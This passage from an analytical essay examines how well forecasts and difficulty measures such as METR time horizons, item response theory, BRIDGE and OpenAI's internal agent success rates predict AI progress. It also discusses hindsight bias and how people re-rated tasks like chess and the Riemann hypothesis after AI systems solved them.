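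The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had stricter questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, including specialists in AI. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams, tried to persuade one another, and could revise their numbers. Most questions were about disasters later in the century, but some were about AI results that would be known within a few years.

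One of these was whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025, so their Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the institute's 2025 review found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. The forecasters underestimated AI progress on all four benchmarks, even after the discussions.

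Most forecasts in the institute's 2025 study of biological risk proved wrong sooner. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of laboratory problems discussed earlier. Most did not expect this before 2030. The institute then evaluated OpenAI's o3 with SecureBio, which helped create the test, and found that the model had reached that level by April 2025.

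The same people had also estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. The 1.5% estimate became relevant five years sooner than most of the forecasters had expected, but the early result did not invalidate it, because it depended on the ability and not on a date.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 was much closer, though she abandoned it within two months. As of 14 January, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours to allow for faster recent progress, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

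By 5 March, she considered this far too conservative. She put more weight on a simple count than on the uncertain 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that were rated at more than eight hours. With ten months left, she thought it implausible that AI agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

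The horizon was hard to measure. METR warned in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable, so the original tasks could no longer settle a forecast with a median of 24 hours. The times for the longer tasks that METR added in November are mostly estimates. If the strongest systems can now manage a working week, as Faisal reports, their horizon is around 40 hours. That is at the upper end of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. The January median would then have been too low by less than one doubling, a much smaller error than those about the Olympiad or the virology test.

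Cotra also questioned whether hours remain the right unit for very long tasks. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a month-long software project splits fairly easily into parts. If AI agents can do each part and keep good records, they may finish the project without being able to do a month-long task that can't be divided. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring how long a large team would take instead. Team time measures something different, so anyone who adopts that unit should record new predictions rather than convert the old ones.

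### Keeping the answers sealed

Forecasters sometimes wait years for an outcome, and by then the test may have leaked or changed. First Proof shortened the wait to about a week by sealing the answers. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already proved the answers and, Scientific American reported, uploaded encrypted proofs, to be unlocked just before midnight on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions with an AI system.

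Encrypting the proof keeps AI systems from finding it online, where only a scrambled version exists. It also prevents the mathematicians from changing the proof unnoticed, because anyone can check that the unlocked file is the one the mathematicians posted. *First Proof* (2026) calls the exercise a preliminary effort towards a more structured benchmark.

The first round controlled the AI side much less strictly than the human side. Anyone could take part, and nobody verified how much help the systems had from people. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) credited OpenAI with solving half of the questions, but the project had not arranged a formal assessment of the answers.

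Research mathematicians contributed ten new problems for the second round, which ran from March to June. The organisers ran the AI systems themselves and asked about 30 mathematicians to judge the solutions. The best of the four systems scored six out of ten according to Nature, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* counted six or seven as basically right. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests AI on unpublished mathematics problems* reports that, for seven of the problems, at least one system produced a correct solution.

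Ten problems are too few to show a trend. A score of six out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. The two rounds also used different questions, and the second allowed human proofs of up to eight pages instead of five.

Sealing the answers also does not record how difficult the problems are. Readers of the first round knew that a mathematician had solved each problem with a proof of at most five pages, but not how long the proof took to find or how likely the mathematician thought an AI system was to succeed. The organisers could add both to the encrypted file with little extra work. With ten advance probabilities, they could calculate a Brier score for each contributor and check whether AI systems failed the problems that contributors had expected them to fail.

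### What a prediction anchors

A working time measures people, but a forecast of when AI will do something depends on beliefs about AI as well as about the task. A simple model separates them. Suppose a forecaster measures difficulty in human working time and thinks a task takes L hours. She believes that the best system's horizon is currently H hours and doubles every D months. She should then expect AI to have an even chance at the task after

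D × log₂(L/H) months

If L is 64, H is 1 and D is 6, the task is six doublings away and she will predict 36 months. Suppose AI reaches that point after only 18 months. The task may have been easier than she thought, with L equal to 8 instead of 64. Progress may have been faster, with D equal to 3. Or AI may already have been better than she knew, with H equal to 8 at the start. Each explanation gives 18 months, so she can't tell from this one early success which belief was wrong.

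Forecasts for several tasks can help show why a forecaster was wrong. Suppose she predicted that AI systems would first succeed at four tasks after 12, 24, 36 and 48 months. If she underestimated the pace of progress, every wait will be shorter by the same proportion, and systems will succeed after perhaps 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. If she underrated the systems that existed when she made the forecast, they will succeed at every task early by the same number of months. If she misjudged a single task, they will succeed at that one out of order and at the others on time.

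On this reasoning, the virology forecasters probably misjudged the task or the AI systems of the day. Most of them expected to wait at least five years, but the result came within a few months. Pace alone would explain the error only if progress had been more than ten times as fast as they assumed. The error in the Olympiad forecast is harder to explain. The superforecasters' median date was 2035, 13 years away, but AI succeeded in three. Faster progress could account for much of the difference, and the errors on the other three benchmarks support this explanation, but the participants may also have overestimated how hard Olympiad problems are for machines. Cotra's forecast avoids part of this ambiguity because she predicted the horizon itself and did not have to judge any particular task.

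A dated forecast can't change when a system later solves the task, so it guards against relabelling the task's difficulty afterwards. But it is an imperfect difficulty anchor, because forecasters look at what current AI systems get wrong before they answer. It measures how hard people expected the task to be for AI, given what they knew that year. Two tasks are comparable on this measure only if the same people forecast both at about the same time. A task that forecasters in 2022 placed ten years away may have been easier than one that forecasters in 2026 place three years away.

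Forecasters can remove most of a prediction's dependence on the pace of AI progress by making it conditional. They can ask how likely the first system with a 40-hour time horizon is to solve a problem, instead of asking when AI will solve it. The forecast is still valid if that system arrives two years early, so a surprising result is more likely to mean that the forecaster misjudged the problem. This approach requires a trustworthy measure of the time horizon, which METR's current tasks may not provide at 40 hours. Somebody must also try the problem with that system, because otherwise the forecast can't be checked.

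## Testing whether these measures predict what AI finds hard

AI results can't influence a difficulty rating that was fixed in advance, but the rating may still predict them poorly. To test this, researchers compare ratings with how hard the tasks turned out to be for AI, which they usually estimate with item response theory.

### Estimating difficulty from successes and failures

Raw failure rates can mislead, because a task that three weak systems failed may be easier than one that a single strong system failed. Item response theory deals with this by estimating every system's ability and every task's difficulty together. Researchers call the resulting estimate for a task its *latent difficulty*.

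The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each system one number for ability, θ, and each task one number for difficulty, b. The system's chance of success, p, depends only on the gap between them:

log(p/(1−p)) = θ − b

When a system's ability equals a task's difficulty, the log-odds of success are zero, so the system succeeds half the time. The table shows each system's chance of success on each task, for three imaginary systems and three tasks.

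| | Task 1 (difficulty 0) | Task 2 (difficulty 1) | Task 3 (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (ability 0) | 50% | 27% | 5% |
| System B (ability 1) | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| System C (ability 2) | 88% | 73% | 27% |

In practice, researchers estimate the abilities and difficulties from success rates like these. System A's log-odds are 0 on task 1 and −3 on task 3, so task 3 is three units harder. System C's log-odds are 2 and −1, which also puts task 3 three units above task 1, even though C fails it less often than A. If the model fits, replacing weak systems with strong ones changes the failure rates but not the difficulties.

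The model fits only if systems improve evenly across tasks. Suppose developers train a fourth system, D, heavily on problems like task 3, and it solves each of the three tasks 88% of the time. The three tasks would look equally difficult from D's results alone. Adding D to the data would lower the estimated difficulty of task 3, although the task hasn't changed.

### A scale with no outside unit

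The success rates determine only the gaps between the ability and difficulty numbers. If you add 100 to every number in the table, all nine percentages stay the same. They also stay the same if you double every number and halve the effect of each unit on the log-odds. The analysis therefore ranks systems and compares the gaps between them, but an ability of 102 has no meaning in hours, money or anything else outside the data.

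The Epoch Capabilities Index is a scale of this kind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2025) describes the method, which estimates one difficulty for each benchmark rather than for each task. This makes it possible to compare systems that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old system was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new one only on a hard benchmark, a third system tested on both can link them.

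The order of models can still depend on which benchmarks are used. Epoch AI's method ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, but Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), who applied item response theory to a different set of benchmarks in *BRIDGE*, ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above it. They suspect the choice of benchmarks explains the difference.

The missing unit matters most for claims about the pace of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can tell whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down without a scale on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius does for heat. Lewis thinks no existing measure of AI capability has this property. In the table above, one unit of ability raises a system's chance of success from 50% to 73% on task 1 and from 5% to 12% on task 3. These gains are equal in the model, but someone who needs task 1 done reliably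 would value them very differently from someone who needs task 3 done even once.

### Converting AI results into human time

Liu and colleagues set out to give latent difficulty a human unit without timing people on every new benchmark. Their method, BRIDGE, uses a slightly richer model than Rasch's:

log(p/(1−p)) = a(θ − b)

The extra number, a, differs from task to task and measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. If a is zero, every system has the same chance of solving the task, so the result gives no information about ability.

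Liu and colleagues fitted this model to results from five benchmarks, including the 170 tasks in METR's 2025 study. They had results for 51% of the possible pairs of system and task. The missing results made little difference to the ranking of tasks by difficulty. When they deleted half of the results they had and repeated the analysis, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original.

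Liu and colleagues then compared the latent difficulty of METR's tasks with the time humans took on them. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variation when time was plotted on a logarithmic scale, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26. If a task with a difficulty of 0 takes a person ten minutes, one with a difficulty of 3 should take about 115 minutes. They used this line to predict human times for the other benchmarks from AI results alone.

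Liu and colleagues checked the predictions against the first solve times in Cybench, a benchmark built from hacking competitions. About 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded time, but they accounted for only 45% of the variation between tasks. Two language models that estimated the times from the task descriptions generally overestimated them. Liu and colleagues excluded every Cybench task that no AI system had solved, because the difficulty estimates for those tasks are unreliable.

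BRIDGE passes only one of the three tests of a difficulty anchor. Its ratings have a common unit, but they don't predate the AI results or come from a different source. People supplied the times for the calibration, but a new task's rating comes from the results of the AI systems that attempted it, so it is as circular as a rating based on how many AI systems fail. For example, if a task takes people eight hours but current systems solve it as often as they solve half-hour tasks, BRIDGE would rate it at half an hour, and a system that solved it would get credit for half an hour of work.

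Researchers could reduce the problem by calculating the ratings from systems released before a certain date, freezing them, and using them only to judge later systems. The ratings would then predate the results they are compared with, but they would still describe what was hard for the older systems. They would also be missing for tasks that none of those systems could do.

BRIDGE also estimates that the length of task the best systems can manage doubles about every six months. It uses METR's tasks and human times for its conversion to minutes, so this estimate is only partly independent support for METR's findings, although Liu and colleagues present it as independent. If METR's times for long tasks are wrong, BRIDGE's predictions for long tasks will be wrong too.

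### The steps and checks of capability anchoring

Nguyen and Fithian describe a general procedure for putting an outside unit on AI ability, which they call *capability anchoring*. It has three steps.

1. Estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each system from the AI results.
2. Compare the difficulties with some outside information about the tasks, such as human time, and fit a curve that converts one into the other.
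3. Find the difficulty at which a system has an even chance of success, and use the curve to express it in the outside unit.

Suppose tasks 1, 2 and 3 in the earlier table take a person 15 minutes, one hour and 16 hours. Each unit of difficulty then corresponds to a fourfold increase in human time. System C has an even chance of success at a difficulty of 2, one unit above the one-hour task, so its time horizon is four hours. None of the three tasks takes four hours, so this figure comes from the curve and is right only if the curve is right.

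METR's standard calculation does the first two steps at once and assumes that the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic time scale. Nguyen and Fithian ask when the result should be read as a measure of capability, which is a question of *construct validity* (whether a number measures what it is said to measure). They propose five checks, listed here with an example of how a measure could fail each one.

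| Check | How a measure could fail |
|---|---|
| Are the tasks representative of real work? | Every task has an automatic scorer, but most real work does not |
| Do a single ability and a single difficulty describe the results well? | One system is better at images and another at code |
| Does the outside information mean the same thing for every task, and do researchers measure it well? | Some times come from newcomers and others from regular staff |
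| Does it predict which tasks AI systems fail? (predictiveness) | Systems fail five-minute tasks as often as five-hour tasks |
| Do equal steps in it represent equal steps in difficulty? (comparability) | The first tenfold increase in time adds little difficulty and the next adds a lot |

Nguyen and Fithian test only predictiveness and comparability, and assume that METR's data pass the first three checks. Their results therefore can't show whether METR's tasks represent real work or whether the human times are accurate.

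### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They fitted a curve that could bend, requiring only that a task's difficulty for AI never fall as the time humans need for it rises. They judged the relationship between human time and difficulty to be strong across the whole set, comparing it with a line on which human time would explain half of the variation in difficulty.

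Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, however, the curve is nearly flat. Tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take a few minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Errors in the human times are unlikely to explain the flat stretch, though they could blur the relationship. The stretch covers a 15-fold range, while the average time of four successful human attempts is usually within a factor of 1.65 of the true value.

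The flat stretch means that two equal jumps in time horizon can represent very different gains in ability. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, but the first requires a much smaller gain. Suppose, for illustration, that a 3-minute task has a difficulty of 1.0, a 30-minute task 1.2 and a 5-hour task 3.5. A system with an ability of 1.0 has a horizon of 3 minutes and already solves 30-minute tasks 45% of the time. If its ability rises by 0.2, it solves them 50% of the time and its horizon becomes 30 minutes. To reach 5 hours, its ability must rise by another 2.3, more than ten times as much.

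To test whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted their models to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. They scored the predictions on 12 measures, including versions of the Brier score, and both models beat the straight-line version on all 12. The improvement was clear when the systems were pooled, but for most individual systems it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

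Most of the gain came from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes. For some of these, the new estimate fell outside METR's 95% confidence interval. For the strongest systems, the bent curve and the straight line give almost the same horizon. The correction therefore matters more for interpreting progress from a few years ago than for the latest figures. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially.

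Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities from the first step without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of how able each system was on these tasks, even where the times in minutes are misleading. Someone who wants to know only whether progress was steady could use the abilities and avoid the flat stretch, though the abilities have no unit.

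Human time also leaves much of the variation in AI success between tasks unexplained. When a system attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the chances of success predicted from human time were right for each task and the attempts were independent, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases. METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks that take humans about two hours showed the same pattern.

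The curve could bend again among tasks longer than 30 hours, the limit of METR's older set. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same line. This matters now that METR is reporting horizons of around a working week. If 40-hour tasks are only slightly harder for AI than 10-hour tasks, a small improvement would take a system from one to the other, and the doubling time would look very short. If difficulty instead rose unusually steeply with task length, rapid progress would look like a stall, and a straight-line fit would not reveal either change in slope.

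### Work on which human time predicts poorly

METR's main tasks all involve software, and the relationship is weaker elsewhere. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and Cheng of METR tried the method on other kinds of task. For questions about videos, they found a low correlation between human time and AI success, and doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. One possible reason is that a person may have to watch an hour of video to answer a simple question, so the time reflects the video's length more than the question's difficulty.

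*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, covers a much wider range of work, drawing on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the labour market. Nguyen and Fithian report that human time was a poor predictor there too. They point out that a single scale of difficulty might still describe such tasks well. Researchers would then need something other than human time to predict where a task falls on that scale.

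A time horizon calculated from such data would be very unstable. On METR's software tasks, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.6 each time the task length doubles, so an improvement of 0.6 in a system's log-odds doubles its horizon. If the log-odds fell by only 0.1 per doubling, the same improvement would double the horizon six times, for example from one hour to 64 hours.

Desktop computer work falls between these cases. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on 108 office and professional tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using a policy document, emailed receipts, bank records and an old report. Two annotators timed each task, and the researchers rated tasks under 30 minutes as easy for people, those up to two hours as medium, and longer ones as hard. They rated a task as hard for agents if the average partial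 score of five AI models was below 0.3, and easy if it was above 0.7.

| Difficulty for people | Share that was hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Easy (under 30 minutes) | 44.4% |
| Medium (30 minutes to 2 hours) | 57.4% |
| Hard (over 2 hours) | 76.3% |

Tasks that are harder for people tend to be harder for agents, but the relationship is loose. The percentages fit a set of 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard tasks, of which 68 (63%) were hard for agents. Among tasks that take a person more than two hours, the share that was hard for agents rises only to 76%. The figure for easy tasks is based on four tasks out of nine, so the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

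The easy tasks that agents failed show that the time a task takes a person misses some of what makes it hard for AI. In a travel-booking task, a promotional window keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time it clicks. BRIDGE would overestimate how long this task takes a person because AI systems fail at it, just as it underestimates the time for an eight-hour task that AI finds easy.

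Human time did better at predicting whether agents finished a task completely. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, while none of the models plotted in *OSWORLD 2.0* completed any task longer than 163 minutes. But the success rates on short tasks were far lower than METR's results would suggest. METR put the time horizon of Opus 4.6, the previous model in Anthropic's series, at about 12 hours. This implies that Opus 4.6 would complete roughly 90% of 45-minute tasks, if its success rate falls with task length as steeply as most models' do.

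Part of that gap comes from strict scoring, since a desktop task has 27 checkpoints on average and counts as complete only if the system passes all of them. The rest suggests that an hour of human work on a desktop is harder for these systems than an hour of human work on code. A time horizon measured on one kind of work therefore doesn't transfer directly to another, even where human time predicts success reasonably well within each kind.

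### OpenAI's success rates on its own research

Even within software, benchmarks don't always represent real work, so records from AI companies are valuable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from its researchers without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results, grouped by how long OpenAI estimates a person would need for each task.

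| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did worse on longer tasks in both months, as the time-horizon approach would predict. But the kind of task mattered more than a doubling in length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

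OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise since March can't be attributed to better agents alone. For example, if monitoring made up 10% of the work and serving code the other 90%, the average success rate would be about 30%. If monitoring rose to 40%, the average would reach 47% without any improvement in the agents. The rise could also understate the improvement, if researchers responded to better agents by giving them harder work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that interviewees at OpenAI still criticised the agents' research judgement.

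With two bands for each month, we can fit METR's curve to the figures and estimate approximate horizons. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the bands, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, slightly slower than the 4.3 months that METR calculated in January. The 80% horizon hardly grew, from 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, especially at 80%, where the horizons are much shorter than the shortest tasks in the table.

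### Naam's case against the benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks records like OpenAI's show that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. He compares the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time with the length that forecasters estimate from benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. By the same comparison, the forecast in AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid progress published in 2025, is more than 110 times too high.

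For the best system on 1 September 2026, Naam calculates a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply actual 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by its two bands. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

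The low internal figures appear to be right, but the benchmarks may not be wrong by a factor of 33 or more, because the benchmark figure in the comparison is itself an extrapolation. Forecasters convert a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no unit, into a METR horizon using the relationship seen in earlier systems. The 26.7 hours is also beyond the range that METR's older tasks can measure reliably. An error in the conversion would make the benchmarks look wrong in Naam's comparison even if METR's own measurements were sound.

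METR and OpenAI may also be measuring different kinds of human time. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the company's code, a two-hour task at OpenAI might take one of METR's contractors 10 to 36 hours. Adjusting for this would shrink the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

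METR and OpenAI also score success differently. In METR's tests, an agent succeeds if a program accepts its answer. OpenAI requires the agent to finish without human intervention, so an agent that does three hours of useful work and then needs one correction counts as a failure. Some of OpenAI's tasks may also be impossible to finish without help, because the instructions leave something out or the idea doesn't work. METR removes such problems from its tasks where it can, but a researcher who delegates real work often can't know about them in advance.

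An 80% standard is especially sensitive to impossible tasks. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's October figures were impossible, the success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the 80% horizon would be about 34 minutes instead of 16.

The gap is smaller at a 50% standard. The strongest systems can reportedly do tasks that take a person about 40 hours, roughly 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's figures. Differences in how well people know the code could account for most or all of that gap, although the 40-hour figure relies largely on estimated human times. The 50% horizon also grew at close to the benchmark rate, so Naam's claim that real progress is much slower depends heavily on using an 80% standard.

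Naam's point about the kind of task is stronger. Benchmark builders prefer work that a program can mark as right or wrong, so benchmarks favor well-defined problems. Developers also have reason to train on such problems. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding successful attempts) has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. AI systems may therefore be unusually good at the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, and adjusting for human time or scoring would not remove that advantage.

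OpenAI could find out how much of the gap comes from each of these causes. It could pay outside engineers to do a random sample of its delegated tasks, which would show how its time estimates compare with METR's. It could also record the reason for each failure, and in particular whether a person could have finished the task from the same instructions.

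## How solved tasks are re-rated, and what that does to forecasts

Even a difficulty rating that predicts AI results well will mislead forecasters if people change it after seeing the results. They can do this without noticing because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an outcome was likely all along once you know it.

### Experiments on hindsight

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, about 370 students read 150-word accounts of real events they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of those groups. Everyone then estimated how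 probable each outcome had been, given the account.

Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one the reported outcome seemed more probable to those who had read it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. False outcomes had this effect as well as true ones. Students who had read of a British victory also gave more weight to the British officers learning caution after early defeats than those who had read of a Gurkha victory did.

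Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and answered as they thought they would have without it, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. So when an expert explains in December how hard a problem looked in January, the answer partly reflects what the expert has learned since.

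People also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Later they unexpectedly asked more than 100 of the students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of these students tended to remember their estimates as higher than they had been. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. In Fischhoff and Beyth's linear fit, a student who had given such an event a 20% chance would typically remember giving it about 61%.

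FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 study and two failed ones. The successful attempt, with 890 participants, found an average shift of 0.6 standard deviations. The failures are a reason not to subtract Fischhoff's ten points from every expert's opinion as a standard correction.

None of these participants rated the difficulty of a task, let alone one that an AI system had solved. Fischhoff's design would suit a test of whether people rate a task as easier or harder after learning that an AI system has solved it. A researcher could give mathematicians descriptions of obscure open problems, tell a randomly chosen half of the mathematicians that an AI system had found the solution, and compare the two groups' difficulty ratings.

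### Redefining what is distinctively human

In the most closely related experiments on reactions to AI, published in 2023, the psychologists Santoro and Monin tested whether people who feel that AI threatens their uniqueness change their idea of what it means to be human. They ran five studies at Stanford University with 5,111 participants.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study in which Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes and asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The gap was small for ten of them, including using logic, using language and remembering things, and large for the other ten, including having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and being moral. About 800 people then read an article about either an AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human.

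Participants who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than did participants who had read about trees. In another experiment, telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Santoro and Monin had also expected participants to rate the attributes shared with AI as less essential, but this did not happen.

These were ratings of human nature, so they are only indirect evidence about task difficulty. They suggest that people react to AI progress less by belittling what machines can do than by caring more about what machines can't do yet. If people rating task difficulty reacted the same way, they would leave the old tasks' ratings alone and shift their attention to new tasks. This can distort a forecast as badly as relabelling, as the worked example below shows.

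### Chess before and after Deep Blue

Santoro and Monin named their finding after the AI effect, the older idea that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the AI history *Machines Who Think*, described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's practical successes and leave AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* attributes the best-known version to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." If hard tasks are defined this way, AI's success rate on them is always zero.

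Hofstadter himself re-rated chess, and both his earlier and later views are on record. In that book, published in 1979, he speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, although it could do nothing except play chess. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

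He had changed his mind about which abilities chess requires, and he had good evidence, since the machine plainly lacked the general intelligence he had thought necessary. But chess had not become easier for people. The Elo system rates players by their results against one another, and Kasparov's rating of about 2,800 represented the same playing strength after the game as before it. Anyone who followed chess programs' Elo ratings could see the programs improve for decades, whatever they thought about intelligence.

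### The Riemann hypothesis

A better-documented case comes from mathematics in late 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. On 10 August, Anthropic (2026) reported that a staff member had given its Claude model the "unreasonable challenge" of proving it. Claude failed, as the company said readers might have expected. It did make progress on a related question, showing that at least 67.2% of the zeros of a certain function behave as the hypothesis requires, up from 41.6%. Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved".

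The forecasts were just as cautious. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast was for a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before the proof appeared. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't update their numbers regularly, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

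On 20 November, 102 days after Anthropic's report, the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. They released the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts its length at 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof was correct.

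Several people who commented after the proof did not change their rating of the problem's difficulty. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, called the proof perhaps the most momentous event in modern mathematics, and compared it to waking up to find that a mountain outside the bedroom window had gone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that people could previously suspect that the famous problems AI solved just happened to be easy for machines. He thought the Riemann hypothesis was different because, over three decades, people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

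Alpöge's statement contains a small example of hindsight. One step of the proof uses a chain of operations, and Claude suggested a length of √X, where X is the size of the sum they were studying. Alpöge wrote that this would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, then added, "And yet, what else could it be?" He may have been half joking, but within two sentences he seems to treat the choice first as astonishing and then as inevitable.

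In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede still describe the Riemann hypothesis as widely regarded as the most important problem in mathematics, but they propose that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. The AI proof fails by this standard. This has the same effect on the record as calling the problem easy, since a solved problem goes back to being counted as unsolved.

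Philosophers were already demanding proofs that people could understand in the 1970s, when a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. That demand is reasonable, but forecasters who asked when the hypothesis would be proved needed a rule for what counts as a proof before the announcement. They could record separate dates for a checked proof and for one that mathematicians understand.

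### OpenAI's release of 6 October

OpenAI released a large batch of results on open problems six weeks before the Riemann proof. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), from the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts, collected signed responses from mathematicians within days of the release, to record their reactions before they had time to reconsider.

One result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Under it, the error in estimating the number of primes up to x grows no faster than some fixed power of x below 1. Under the full hypothesis, that power is roughly a half. Tim Santens wrote that he had considered a proof of the weaker hypothesis "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu, who works in group theory, found almost all of that field's major open problems on the list. Henry Wilton named three that he cared about, including the Cannon conjecture, and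 said there were at least ten more. None of the three called the problems easy or minor now that a machine had solved them.

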